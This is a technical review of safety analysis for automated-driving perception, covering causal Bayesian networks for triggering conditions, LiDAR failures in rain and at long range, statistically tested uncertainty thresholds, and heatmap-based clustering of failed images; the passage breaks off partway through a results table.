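Triggering conditions often occur together. Dense traffic hides pedestrians behind other vehicles, and snow often comes with poor light. If a detector misses more objects on dark, snowy days, the cause may be the darkness, the snow or both, and an engineer who guesses wrong may choose a remedy that does not help. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to separate such influences and demonstrates it on an imaginary perception system. The probabilities in its examples are invented, so the results illustrate the method and are not estimates of how often real sensors fail.

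### Fault trees with triggering conditions

They compare their method with the fault tree, whose gates link basic events to the unwanted event. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all do. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) gives the example of a lock in Utrecht with an underwater camera. Members of the public who see waiting fish on the video can ring a virtual doorbell, and the lock operator can also watch the video. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to act. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just sufficient for the unwanted event. The two minimal cut sets here are the electricity failure alone, and the public and the operator failing together.

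In the driving example, two different sensors are used to detect the same object, each with its own recognition software. The unwanted event is that the car misses the object, which normally requires both sensors to miss it. The basic events of the fault tree are triggering conditions. Either a small object or heavy occlusion (something hiding most of the object) is enough to activate the insufficiency of sensor 1. The insufficiency of sensor 2 becomes active only if traffic is dense and the object is far away. A node for the active insufficiency sits between the triggers and each sensor's output. The tree does not model time, unlike the fault tree for missed frames in the approach to a stopped vehicle.

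In *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, Portinale and Bobbio (2013) write that the major weak point of fault trees is the assumption that basic events are independent. In the driving example, the tree gives heavy occlusion a probability of 10% whatever the traffic. In Gansch and colleagues' more detailed model, the average is still 10%, but heavy occlusion affects 15.4% of objects in dense traffic and 5.4% in light traffic. Dense traffic and heavy occlusion therefore occur together for 6.2% of objects, whereas multiplying their separate probabilities, as the tree does, would give 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%.

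### Component fault and deficiency trees

A fault tree for a whole vehicle can become too large for one person to draw. Siemens therefore uses a modular version, the component fault and deficiency tree. Each component has its own small tree, which connects to those of neighbouring components. Different experts can write these trees and reuse them in other projects. Zeller explains in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* that each tree can contain both ordinary failures, such as broken hardware, and deficiencies, which are insufficiencies combined with their triggering conditions.

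The Siemens patent *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024) shows a component in which an OR gate joins a hardware failure and a deficiency of the learning algorithm. An AND gate connects the result to a mitigation, such as a monitor that checks the network while it runs, so an error leaves the component only if the monitor misses it. In a hypothetical example, the hardware fails in 1 of 10,000 detections, the deficiency causes an error in 1 of 100, and the monitor catches 90% of errors. The component then passes on an error in about (0.0001 + 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.00101 of detections, or about 1 in 1,000.

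Zeller tried the method on a small rover that brakes for obstacles, using ultrasonic sensors and a camera with a pedestrian-detection network. The trees let engineers check which combinations of failures and deficiencies could lead to a collision or an unintended stop, and where a mitigation was missing. The trees did not include probabilities. The patent allows for them, but in 2023 Zeller listed how to quantify deficiencies as an unsolved problem and suggested using Bayesian networks. Zeller also questioned whether engineers should always merge an insufficiency with its trigger, since modelling them as separate elements suits some cases better.

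### Observing a condition and setting it

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states the variables pointing to it can take. Portinale and Bobbio show how to convert any fault tree into such a network. Each basic event and each gate becomes a variable, and the table for an AND gate gives a failure probability of 1 when all inputs have failed and 0 otherwise. Engineers can then relax the tree's restrictions by letting one trigger influence another, giving a trigger more than two states, or replacing the ones and zeros with probabilities in between.

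In a causal Bayesian network, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. An arrow from light level to missed detections means that changing the light can change how many objects the detector misses, but changing the detector's output does not affect the light. The arrows of an ordinary Bayesian network need not follow cause and effect. In such a network, reversing the arrow would describe the data equally well, because Bayes' theorem can convert the probability of a miss at each light level into the probability of each light level given a miss.

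An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. In the diagram, it removes every arrow that points to X, because the usual causes of X no longer determine it. Gansch and colleagues illustrate the difference between observing and intervening with a camera, using three levels of luminance (the light intensity of an object) and three kinds of weather. It is sunny 60% of the time, rainy 30% and snowy 10%. Weather affects the luminance, and both affect the share of objects that the detector misses:

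| Luminance | Misses in sun | Misses in rain | Misses in snow | Overall, when observed | Overall, when set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 3.5% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.0% | 8.0% | 10.5% | 4.76% | 5.85% |

The detector misses 5.5% of all objects. Going by the observed rates, more light always seems to help. But when luminance is high, the weather is sunny 82.5% of the time, rainy 15% and snowy only 2.5%, so the observed rate is

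P(miss | luminance = high) = 0.04 × 0.825 + 0.08 × 0.15 + 0.105 × 0.025 = 4.76%.

Setting the luminance to high does not improve the weather, so the calculation for an intervention uses the ordinary weather frequencies:

P(miss | do(luminance = high)) = 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.105 × 0.1 = 5.85%.

Weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes the correlation between luminance and misses differ from the causal effect. Bright light appears to help only because better weather accompanies it. Setting the luminance to high causes more misses than setting it to low or medium, and at any fixed weather, medium luminance is best.

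The second calculation is an instance of back-door adjustment, which estimates the effect of an intervention from observations alone. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, give the general formula:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) × P(S = s).

S stands for the variables to adjust for, here the weather. They must block every path that links X and Y through an arrow into X, and none of them may be an effect of X. Whether they meet these conditions depends on the diagram. If the time of day also affected both luminance and detection and nobody had recorded it, the 5.85% figure could be wrong even with unlimited data.

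### Brightening the images

Suppose an engineer wants to adjust the brightness of the camera images before they reach the detector. Based on the observed rates, the engineer might choose software that changes half of the medium images to bright and 10% of the dark images to medium, and leaves bright images unchanged. The miss rate then rises from 5.50% to 5.66%, or about 160 more missed objects in every 100,000.

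An engineer who relied on the intervention results would aim for medium brightness. The software would leave medium images unchanged, convert 40% of bright images to medium, and treat dark images as before. This would lower the miss rate to 5.39%. If the software could convert every image to medium, the rate would be 5.10%.

Both calculations assume that brightening an image with software affects the detector in the same way as a brighter object would. But brightening may amplify noise or fail to recover lost detail. An engineer could also avoid the inference by running the detector on brightened recordings and counting the misses. Statistical adjustment is more valuable where nobody can carry out the experiment. For example, Koopmann and colleagues study the effect of slippery roads and point out that researchers cannot justify creating black ice in real traffic to measure its effect.

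### Ranking the triggers

For the two-sensor system, Gansch and colleagues replace the fault tree with a causal network in which traffic density and object size affect occlusion. Most triggers now have three states. Occlusion, for example, can be absent, partial or heavy. The gates are no longer deterministic, because a model of objects and traffic omits many details that affect the outcome. If both sensors miss an object, the fused output misses it 95% of the time. If only one sensor misses it, the fused output misses it once in 10,000 cases.

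Sensor 1 misses 1.5% of objects, sensor 2 misses 1.2%, and the car misses about 1.9 in 10,000. That is roughly 6% more than it would miss if the sensors' misses were independent, because dense traffic makes both sensors worse.

The risk reduction worth, a standard measure for fault trees, is the overall failure rate divided by the rate when a basic event is absent. For dense traffic, the value in the network is about 3.6, so keeping the car out of dense traffic would still leave more than a quarter of the original miss rate. In the fault tree the value is infinite, because sensor 2 cannot fail there without dense traffic. An engineer relying on the tree might therefore conclude that avoiding dense traffic would eliminate the misses.

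Two causal measures suit the network better. The relative causal effect (RCE), which Koopmann and colleagues had defined for conditions with two states, compares a condition with a normal reference state:

RCE = P(miss | do(X = x)) / P(miss | do(X = reference)).

The interventional risk reduction worth (IRRW) compares the present miss rate with the rate if the variable were always in its reference state:

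IRRW = P(miss) / P(miss | do(X = reference)).

| Triggering condition | Share of objects | Reference state | RCE | IRRW of the variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 40% | Light traffic | 9.64 | 4.64 |
| Distant object | 30% | Close object | 5.36 | 2.31 |
| Heavy occlusion | 10% | No occlusion | 3.95 | 1.97 |
| Small object | 20% | Normal size | 2.66 | 1.14 |

The order is the same in both columns, but it could differ because the RCE ignores how often a condition occurs. A trigger that raised the miss rate fiftyfold but affected only one object in 10,000 would have an IRRW of about 1.005, so removing it would barely change the total miss rate. It might still deserve attention as a systematic weakness.

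The IRRW also depends on the choice of reference. It is low for object size partly because the calculation replaces large objects, which the sensors rarely miss, with normal ones.

Occlusion is the only trigger in this network with causes of its own. Unoccluded objects also tend to be larger and to appear in lighter traffic, so the observed miss rates overstate the benefit of removing occlusion. The risk reduction worth calculated from these rates is 2.49, which corresponds to a 60% fall in misses. Removing occlusion alone would reduce misses by about 49%.

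### Pairs of triggers and single paths

Engineers can also set two triggers at once, much as they would look for cut sets in a fault tree. The worst pair is heavy occlusion and dense traffic, which raises the miss rate about 32-fold, from 0.24 in 10,000 for unoccluded objects in light traffic to a still low 7.6 in 10,000. Heavy occlusion alone raises the rate about fourfold, and dense traffic alone raises it about eightfold. Their effects multiply because each acts mainly on a different sensor, and both sensors normally have to miss an object for the system to miss it.

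Gansch and colleagues report that pairs of conditions affecting only one sensor rank relatively low. This is true of small size and heavy occlusion, which affect sensor 1 and together raise the rate by a factor of 9.7. It is less true of sensor 2, because dense traffic and a distant object act mostly on that sensor but raise the rate by a factor of 23. Heavy occlusion and a distant object affect both sensors and raise it by a factor of 20.

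By their figures, both sensors miss the object in almost 99% of the cases where the car misses it. They also conclude that a better fusion algorithm would reduce misses substantially, but it could do so only by finding objects that neither sensor reported, perhaps by using weak signals that each sensor discards.

Dense traffic affects the result along two paths. It hides more objects from sensor 1 and directly makes sensor 2 perform worse. To separate these effects, the calculation treats traffic as dense for sensor 2 but light for occlusion, and then does the reverse. This is counterfactual because traffic on a road cannot be both dense and light at once. The calculation is possible here because the two paths leave the traffic variable by different arrows and the model has no hidden confounder.

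The path through sensor 2 alone multiplies the miss rate by 8.13 and accounts for 82% of the increase. The path through occlusion alone multiplies it by 1.19 and accounts for 2%. The remaining 15% or so appears only when traffic acts along both paths, because the system misses an object only when both sensors miss it. An engineer worried about dense traffic should therefore start with sensor 2, even though heavy occlusion and dense traffic are the worst combination.

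### Supplying the network with data

The method needs a diagram and probabilities. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the diagram and to estimate the probabilities from data, because people judge probabilities poorly. They leave learning the diagram from data to future work. Experts also drew the diagram for *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), which notes that learning it from data is difficult. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) learns the diagram from data for a model that predicts lane changes, then changes variables such as the time to a collision from safe to critical values to see how the predicted manoeuvre changes.

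Every variable also needs a precise definition. Koopmann and colleagues point out that American meteorologists call rain heavy above 7.6 millimetres an hour, while the German weather service uses a threshold of 10. Rain at 9 millimetres an hour would be a triggering condition under the American definition but not the German one, and a badly chosen threshold can hide a real effect.

Simulation can supply the data, but the results depend on what the simulator includes. Neurohr sampled 900 combinations of conditions in CARLA for a junction where a cyclist ignored the car's right of way. The car had a front camera and a trained detection network, and the outcome was how hard the car needed to brake. An obstructed view raised the required braking by 2.01 m/s², to 1.82 times its value with a clear view. Low light raised it by 0.85 m/s² compared with bright light. Heavy rain had practically no effect,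 with a ratio of 0.99, because CARLA did not implement precipitation, so this result is not evidence that rain is harmless.

Causal effects can also guide the choice of tests. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) estimate which surrounding vehicles most affect the Apollo driving system's behaviour, and change those vehicles more often in simulation. Their tool found an average of 98.4 distinct violations, compared with 42.4 for the best older method.

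### Whether an active insufficiency is a cause

Gansch and colleagues removed the nodes for active insufficiencies when they replaced the fault tree with a causal network. They argue that these nodes "do not represent actual causal artifacts" and only help a fault tree express probabilities, which a causal network can store in the sensors' tables. Their argument challenges the chain in ISO 21448, in which the active insufficiency produces the error.

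In the tables, Sensor 1 misses 4.95% of small, heavily hidden objects. Its insufficiency could be always active for such objects and cause a miss 4.95% of the time, or it could be active 4.95% of the time and always cause a miss when active. Observing the triggers and the output cannot distinguish these descriptions, because both predict the same misses. Koopmann and colleagues require every variable in a causal diagram to have a definable range of values, but "active" can be defined here only by the misses it is supposed to explain.

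In defence of the ISO model, an intermediate node may represent something engineers can act on. Caltais and colleagues argue that intermediate gates are "not just dummy variables" but can represent real events or subsystems. In the Utrecht example, suppose the public is inattentive but the operator is watching and the electricity works, so the lock opens. If something blocks the alert, the lock stays shut even though the operator is still watching and the electricity still works. A diagram without the alert node could not represent that intervention. Caltais and colleagues also show that two fault trees with the same logic can have different causes when treated as causal models. Portinale and Bobbio's conversion keeps a node for every gate, so moving to a Bayesian network does not in itself require engineers to remove any.

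An insufficiency passes this test if developers can change it while the triggers stay the same, as they can by retraining. If they retrained sensor 1 until it handled heavily hidden objects as well as partly hidden ones, the car's miss rate under the invented tables would fall about 11%, from 1.86 to 1.65 per 10,000, on the same roads and in the same traffic. No node in the causal network corresponds to this change, so the engineer has to represent it by rewriting part of sensor 1's table.

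The objection by Gansch and colleagues is therefore convincing for the active insufficiency, a run-time event that nobody can observe separately from the error. It does not show that the underlying weakness, which ISO 21448 places at design time, has no causal role. That weakness is in the table, but it is hard to see as a cause because it stays constant in data from a single version of the system. Developers could make it a variable by adding a node for the detector's version or its training data, with an arrow to sensor 1, and comparing several trained detectors. Without such a node, they can use the network to rank triggering conditions but not repairs to the detector, which are among the measures Gansch and colleagues recommend.

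## LiDAR detection in rain and at long range

Gansch and colleagues had to invent the probabilities in their two-sensor example. Recordings from real sensors can supply such numbers, but a number measured under one condition may be wrong under another. Researchers have studied this problem closely for LiDAR (light detection and ranging), a type of laser scanner that many automated cars carry alongside cameras. The trigger is a distribution shift. Developers train or tune the detector mostly on dry roads and nearby objects, and the car then drives into rain or has to recognise a vehicle 50 metres ahead.

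### How distance and rain thin out a point cloud

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses in a fixed pattern of directions and calculates the distance to each surface from the time a pulse takes to return. Each return becomes a point in space, and the points from one sweep form a point cloud, or frame. Because the beams spread apart with distance, a car twice as far away is hit by about half as many beams vertically and half as many pulses horizontally, so it returns about a quarter as many points.

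*MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared four roadside sensors. With an 80-beam sensor, 43 beams cross a car at 20 metres, 21 at 40 metres and 10 at 80 metres. The study found that a person needs about 40 points to draw a reliable box around an object. A 16-beam sensor recorded that many points from a car only up to about 20 metres away, while a 128-beam sensor did so beyond 80 metres. Point counts typically differed by less than 4% between day and night, so darkness, a plausible trigger for a camera, hardly changes how many points a LiDAR records from a car.

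Rain removes points from a LiDAR scan and adds false ones. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) describes how droplets produce returns close to the sensor, distant surfaces produce weaker returns, and puddles deflect the laser. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) reports that in simulated rain, the lost points contributed most to missed detections. The effect was strongest for PointPillars, a widely used detector that groups points into vertical columns.

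Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *SPG*, measured the damage in real rain with data from the robotaxi company Waymo. They trained PointPillars on recordings from California and Arizona, where more than 99% of frames were dry, and tested it there and in Kirkland, Washington:

| Test recordings | Points per vehicle | Average precision (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| California and Arizona, almost all dry | 306 | 56.5 |
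| Kirkland, dry | 304 | 56.0 |
| Kirkland, rain | 222 | 34.7 |

The middle row suggests that the rain, rather than the new town, caused the drop. But only about 2% of the Kirkland frames were dry, which is at most about 400 frames, the number in two Waymo recordings. The comparison could therefore depend on a couple of streets where detection was easy.

### Where training leaves a network unconstrained

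Rainy frames made up less than 1% of the Californian and Arizonan recordings, so they had little influence on the training loss. Many weight settings may fit the dry frames equally well but produce different outputs in the rain, and training does little to favor those that work in both. A distribution shift is dangerous when inputs that were rare in training become common on the road.

Distant cars, by contrast, are common in ordinary datasets, but each has few points. In *Improving LiDAR 3D Object Detection via Range-based Point Cloud Density Optimization* (2023), Corral-Soto, Grandhi and colleagues counted roughly 2,000 to 5,000 points on cars within 10 metres of the sensor and 30 to 100 on cars 40 to 50 metres away. When they discarded half of all points within 10 metres and trained a detector on the rest, it was better at detecting objects farther away, although the distant points had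 not changed. They infer that detectors learn mainly from dense, nearby objects.

The root cause at long range therefore lies partly in the data and partly in the sensor. Rebalancing the data cannot restore the shape of a car that returned 30 points, and tuning the point density at each distance raised average precision by a mean of only 1.57 points on one dataset and 0.96 on another across four detectors.

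Weather labels can also mislead. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five detectors on two sets of winter recordings and found that accuracy rose as the snow got heavier. Filtering the falling flakes out of the point clouds improved average precision by 6.72% on one dataset, so the flakes did reduce accuracy, but the upward trend remained. Cars in the heavy-snow frames had more points on them. Yang and Bos suggest that settled snow enlarges a car's surface and scatters more light back to the sensor, but they have not yet tested this. If they are right, falling snow makes detection harder while settled snow makes it easier, and the label "heavy snow" does not separate the two effects.

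### Searching for triggers that experts left out

Adee's doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), supported by Bosch, offers a way to find such hidden influences. The data came from a test car with four LiDARs on its roof, driven mostly on European motorways. A deep network detected other cars, and people labelled the cars that were actually there and the conditions around them.

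Experts first drew a causal Bayesian network. In their diagram, occlusion, reflections from the road, and truncation (part of a car lying outside the sensor's view) lead directly to missed cars. Weather affects road wetness and lighting, which in turn affect reflections. Adee estimated the probabilities separately for each 20 by 10 metre cell of a grid around the car.

The detector missed fewer cars at close range and many more when the cars were largely hidden. Rain raised the miss rate only slightly, which Adee attributes to the rain in the recordings being light. There was too little data on truncation to judge its effect.

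The next step is to look for conditions missing from the diagram. Adee learned the probabilities from 80% of the data and used them to look up how likely each outcome was in the other 20%. An outcome counts as surprising if no more than 5% of the training cases were as improbable. A missed car in full view might be surprising, for example. If more than 5% of the outcomes in a scene are surprising, the method flags the scene and experts look for an explanation.

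The experts attributed about half of the scenes flagged for missed cars to chance. In the others, they most often suspected traffic density or vehicle size, in 20 scenes each. They also found cars on a trailer in five scenes and labelling errors in eight. Labelling errors are not triggering conditions, since the detector may have been right.

To test a candidate condition, Adee added it to the diagram, recalculated the probabilities and counted the flagged scenes again. If the condition explains the surprises, fewer scenes should be flagged.

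| Condition added | What it might explain | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Missed cars | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) | Missed cars | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Type of road | Missed cars | −4.2% | Inconclusive |

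The result for road type was inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from urban roads. The result for truncation was also inconclusive because removing it from the diagram made almost no difference. Adee did not test vehicle size, although it had come up as often as traffic density.

Dense traffic affects both occlusion and missed cars, so the earlier figures for occlusion had to be adjusted for this confounder. In one grid cell, 40 to 60 metres along the road and 30 to 40 metres to the side, the estimated miss rate for largely hidden cars rose from 79% to 95% after adjustment for traffic density. A team with a limit of 80% would have accepted the unadjusted rate but rejected the adjusted one. These figures come from a single cell, so they don't show how large the correction usually is.

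A fall in flagged scenes means that traffic density helps predict misses, but it doesn't show that density causes them. Adee acknowledges that a third variable missing from the diagram could be responsible for the effect. The training and test data also came from the same places and times, which tends to make the estimates look more accurate than they are.

### Rejecting uncertain detections

Once engineers suspect a triggering condition, they need to know whether the detector still meets its targets under that condition. Patel and Jung (2026) developed a test for this in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. Unlike Adee, who studied missed cars, they studied wrong detections, such as a phantom car that makes the vehicle brake or a box that badly misplaces a real car.

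Their detector is an ensemble of four PointPillars networks, which they trained from different random starting points. They built one ensemble for each of two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. A detection counts only if at least three of the four networks produce overlapping boxes, which the software then merges into one. Two indicators measure how uncertain the merged detection is:

- The spatial indicator is 1 minus the average intersection over union of all pairs of boxes. If three boxes overlap pairwise by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the indicator is 0.2.
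- The existence indicator is 1 minus the average confidence of the four networks, with a confidence of zero for any network that found nothing.

The software rejects every detection whose indicator exceeds a threshold. For each frame, Patel and Jung compute the share of accepted detections that are wrong, then average it over all frames. They call this average the false acceptance proportion, and the performance target is to keep it at or below a limit α, for example 1%.

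They choose the threshold with the method of *Learn then Test* (2021). It starts with the strictest of about 100 candidate thresholds and tests whether the data rule out a false acceptance proportion above α, with a 5% chance of error. If the candidate passes, the method tests the next, more lenient one. It stops at the first failure and selects the last threshold that passed. Testing so many candidates does not raise the 5% chance of error, because the method can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test by chance.

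The selected threshold therefore meets the limit with at least 95% probability. This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the data's distribution, provided the examples are independent. It covers only data distributed like those used to select the threshold, so a threshold chosen in clear weather has no guarantee in rain.

### Testing the limit under another condition

Patel and Jung keep the threshold fixed, apply it to recordings from another condition and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion there. If the limit is 10%, for example, the target is "applicable" under the new condition when the interval runs from 4% to 8%, "not applicable" when it runs from 13% to 20%, and "not determined" when it runs from 7% to 14%.

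After a "not applicable" result, the supplier can set a separate threshold for rain, provided the car can detect it, or the manufacturer can restrict where the car operates. After a "not determined" result, the team should record more data and treat the condition as unverified in the meantime.

They applied the test to changes in distance, weather and dataset. They divided near from far at the median detection distance, which was 34.8 metres on KITTI and 21.4 metres on nuScenes. To test weather, they compared daytime nuScenes scenes with and without "rain" in their descriptions. The change of dataset served as a control because it replaces the sensor, the location and the trained detector at once.

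Counting each frame as an independent example gave 240 results over five random divisions of the data, of which 168 were classed as either applicable or not applicable. At the 1% limit, only the transfer of the spatial indicator's threshold from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions. Moving that indicator's threshold from near to far on KITTI failed in one division, and moving the existence indicator's threshold from far to near on nuScenes failed in three.

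No threshold failed in rain at the 1% limit. At the more lenient 10% limit, which Patel and Jung included only for exploration, thresholds moved into rain or to far distances failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator. When thresholds were moved in the opposite directions, the target was applicable every time. The five divisions reuse the same frames, so their agreement does not count as five independent replications.

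### Failures that a separation score does not reveal

Researchers often judge an uncertainty indicator by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. For the transfers that failed, AUROC fell only with distance:

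| Change of condition | Indicator | AUROC | Share of all detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the indicator separated wrong from correct detections as well as before, but there were more wrong ones to begin with. If w is the share of wrong detections before rejection, and the threshold accepts a fraction a of the wrong detections and c of the correct ones, then

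share of wrong detections among those accepted = wa / (wa + (1 − w)c).

Suppose the threshold accepts 15% of wrong detections and 60% of correct ones in both kinds of weather. If w, the share of all detections that are wrong, rises from 33% to 42%, the share of accepted detections that are wrong rises from 11% to 15%, even if AUROC stays the same.

The share of all accepted detections that were wrong rose from 12% in clear scenes to 17% in rainy ones. The average of the per-frame shares rose more, from 9% to 17%, so the wrong detections were also distributed differently among the frames. Rain may not have caused these increases, because the rainy scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. The rain label also does not distinguish falling rain from a wet road.

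The threshold chosen on nuScenes failed on KITTI for a different reason. The four networks agreed more closely on KITTI, where the median spatial indicator for correct detections was 0.12, compared with 0.23 on nuScenes, so the threshold was too lenient. At the 10% limit, it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI but only 8% on nuScenes. A shift of the whole scale does not change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the values. Choosing a new threshold on KITTI would correct this failure, but changing the threshold cannot improve the weaker separation at long range.

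### The price of meeting the limit

A detector can meet a limit on the false acceptance proportion by rejecting all or nearly all detections. Frames without an accepted detection count as zero, so if only 0.5% of frames contain an accepted detection, the detector meets a 1% limit even if all of those detections are wrong.

The actual thresholds came close to this. Where a transferred threshold met the 1% limit, it kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen for the condition itself did little better, with a median of at most 33%. These percentages exclude cars that the ensemble had already missed. Before any threshold was applied, its detections matched 86% of the labelled cars on KITTI but only 40% on nuScenes, where Patel and Jung trained the networks for about half the usual time.

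When the software rejects a correct detection, a real car is missing from the planning software's input. The threshold therefore prevents some false positives but causes false negatives, which may be more dangerous. Patel and Jung call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that the software must report to the planner, and want engineers to test it under the same conditions.

### Frames, sequences and the amount of data needed

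All these results treat frames as independent, but they are not. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds and is labelled every half second, so a roadside bush that the detector mistakes for a car can cause the same error in as many as 40 consecutive frames. Together, those frames provide little more evidence than a single frame would.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If n frames come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

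n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. In one of the five divisions, the rainy test data consisted of 414 frames from at most 24 scenes, or about 17 per scene. If the correlation were 0.5, they would be worth about 45 independent frames. Patel and Jung have not yet measured the actual correlation. They take the cautious course and repeat the analysis with each recorded sequence as a single unit.

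How many units they need depends on the limit. Suppose each unit either fails or does not, and the true failure rate is exactly α. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent units is then (1 − α)ⁿ. To rule out a rate that high with an error probability of δ, this value must be no greater than δ, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the result is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so engineers need 299 units without a single failure. Testing the threshold under a condition takes more than selecting it, because the confidence interval has two ends and leaves only 2.5% for each:

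| Limit α | Failure-free units to select a threshold | Failure-free units to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

These are minimums, since a single failed unit in an ordinary binomial test would raise the required 299 units to 473. The same rule gives the 300,000 approaches to a stopped vehicle that Czarnecki and Kuwajima's collision limit would require.

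Both datasets have enough frames for the 1% limit in every condition but not for the 0.1% limit in any. They fall far short when sequences are counted instead. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, of which 68 were available for selecting a threshold and 67 for testing it, enough only for the 10% limit. Each part contained only 9 to 12 rainy scenes, and KITTI had about 20 drives per part. Both numbers are too small for any limit in the table. With sequences counted, only 5 of the 240 results were still decided, all of them "applicable" at 10%. The failures in rain and at long range became "not determined" or disappeared because no threshold could be selected.

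Under the stricter count by sequence, the results no longer statistically support a conclusion about whether the thresholds work in rain. Patel and Jung fixed their limits and conditions before seeing any results, but they added this count afterwards, and it weakened their findings.

To select and test a threshold for rain at the 1% limit, a team would need at least 299 + 368 = 667 rainy sequences. At 20 seconds each, these total less than four hours of driving, but they would have to come from separate occasions because scenes cut from one drive share the same day, road and weather. The team could record rain more often than it naturally occurs, because the test treats each condition separately. A threshold that meets the limit in both clear weather and rain also meets it for any mixture of the two, provided that each kind of weather on the road resembles the recordings. This reasoning does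 not extend to near and far objects, because a single frame can contain both.

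## Working backwards from failed images to their triggers

Engineers can test a detector in rain only once they suspect that rain matters. Often they start with a few thousand images that the network got wrong and no explanation for the errors. Accuracy scores do not help because they do not distinguish the scenarios in which a network fails (Fahmy, 2023, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair*). Adee's search for surprising scenes needed recordings with labelled conditions, but a group at the University of Luxembourg works from the failed images, so nobody has to list the conditions beforehand.

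### Grouping errors by heatmap

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a method developed with IEE, a company that makes sensors for monitoring people in cars. One of IEE's networks takes a picture of a driver's eye and classifies the driver's gaze into one of eight directions.

HUDD takes every test image that the network got wrong and computes a heatmap, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to the output. The calculation starts with the score of the network's answer and passes it back one layer at a time. If neuron k has relevance Rₖ, the neurons that feed it divide this relevance in proportion to their contributions:

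Rᵢ = Σₖ [aᵢw⁺ᵢₖ / Σⱼ aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ] × Rₖ.

Here, aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and w⁺ᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k, with negative weights counted as zero. At the input layer, the result shows which pixels mattered, such as those of the pupil and part of the eyelid. HUDD uses heatmaps from internal layers, which are less sensitive to irrelevant details such as the background.

The software then measures how far apart two images are by the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps, compared neuron by neuron. Each image starts as its own cluster. The software repeatedly merges the two clusters that add the least variation when combined, and chooses the number of clusters beyond which more splitting would barely make them tighter. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

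An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and names what they have in common. In one of the gaze network's clusters, the eyelid almost hid the pupil. In two others, the gaze was close to the border between two directions. In a fourth, the eye looked straight ahead, which was not one of the eight possible answers.

Fahmy and colleagues call these groups of failed images "root cause clusters", but the feature the images share is usually a triggering condition. For example, a gaze classifier fails when a person looks straight ahead, and the root cause is that the developers left this direction out of the specification. More images cannot fix this error until the developers add "straight ahead" as a ninth answer. More images may help with borderline gazes, for which *HUDD* (2022) also suggests a second camera at a different angle.

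The team retrains the network without using the engineer's explanation. It collects new images, and the software assigns each one to the cluster with the most similar failed images. The software selects new images equal in number to about 30% of the failures, drawing from each cluster in proportion to its size. People label the selected images where necessary. The software then duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters have equal weight, so that common errors do not outweigh rare ones.

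### Results for six networks

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on four networks for monitoring drivers, one for traffic signs and one that decides whether a person is wearing glasses. They compared retraining on the images HUDD selected with two alternatives that used the same number of randomly chosen new images.

| Task | Failed images | Clusters | Clusters with a plausible cause | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After the better alternative |
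|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 13 of 15 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 8 of 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 15 of 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | Not tested | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
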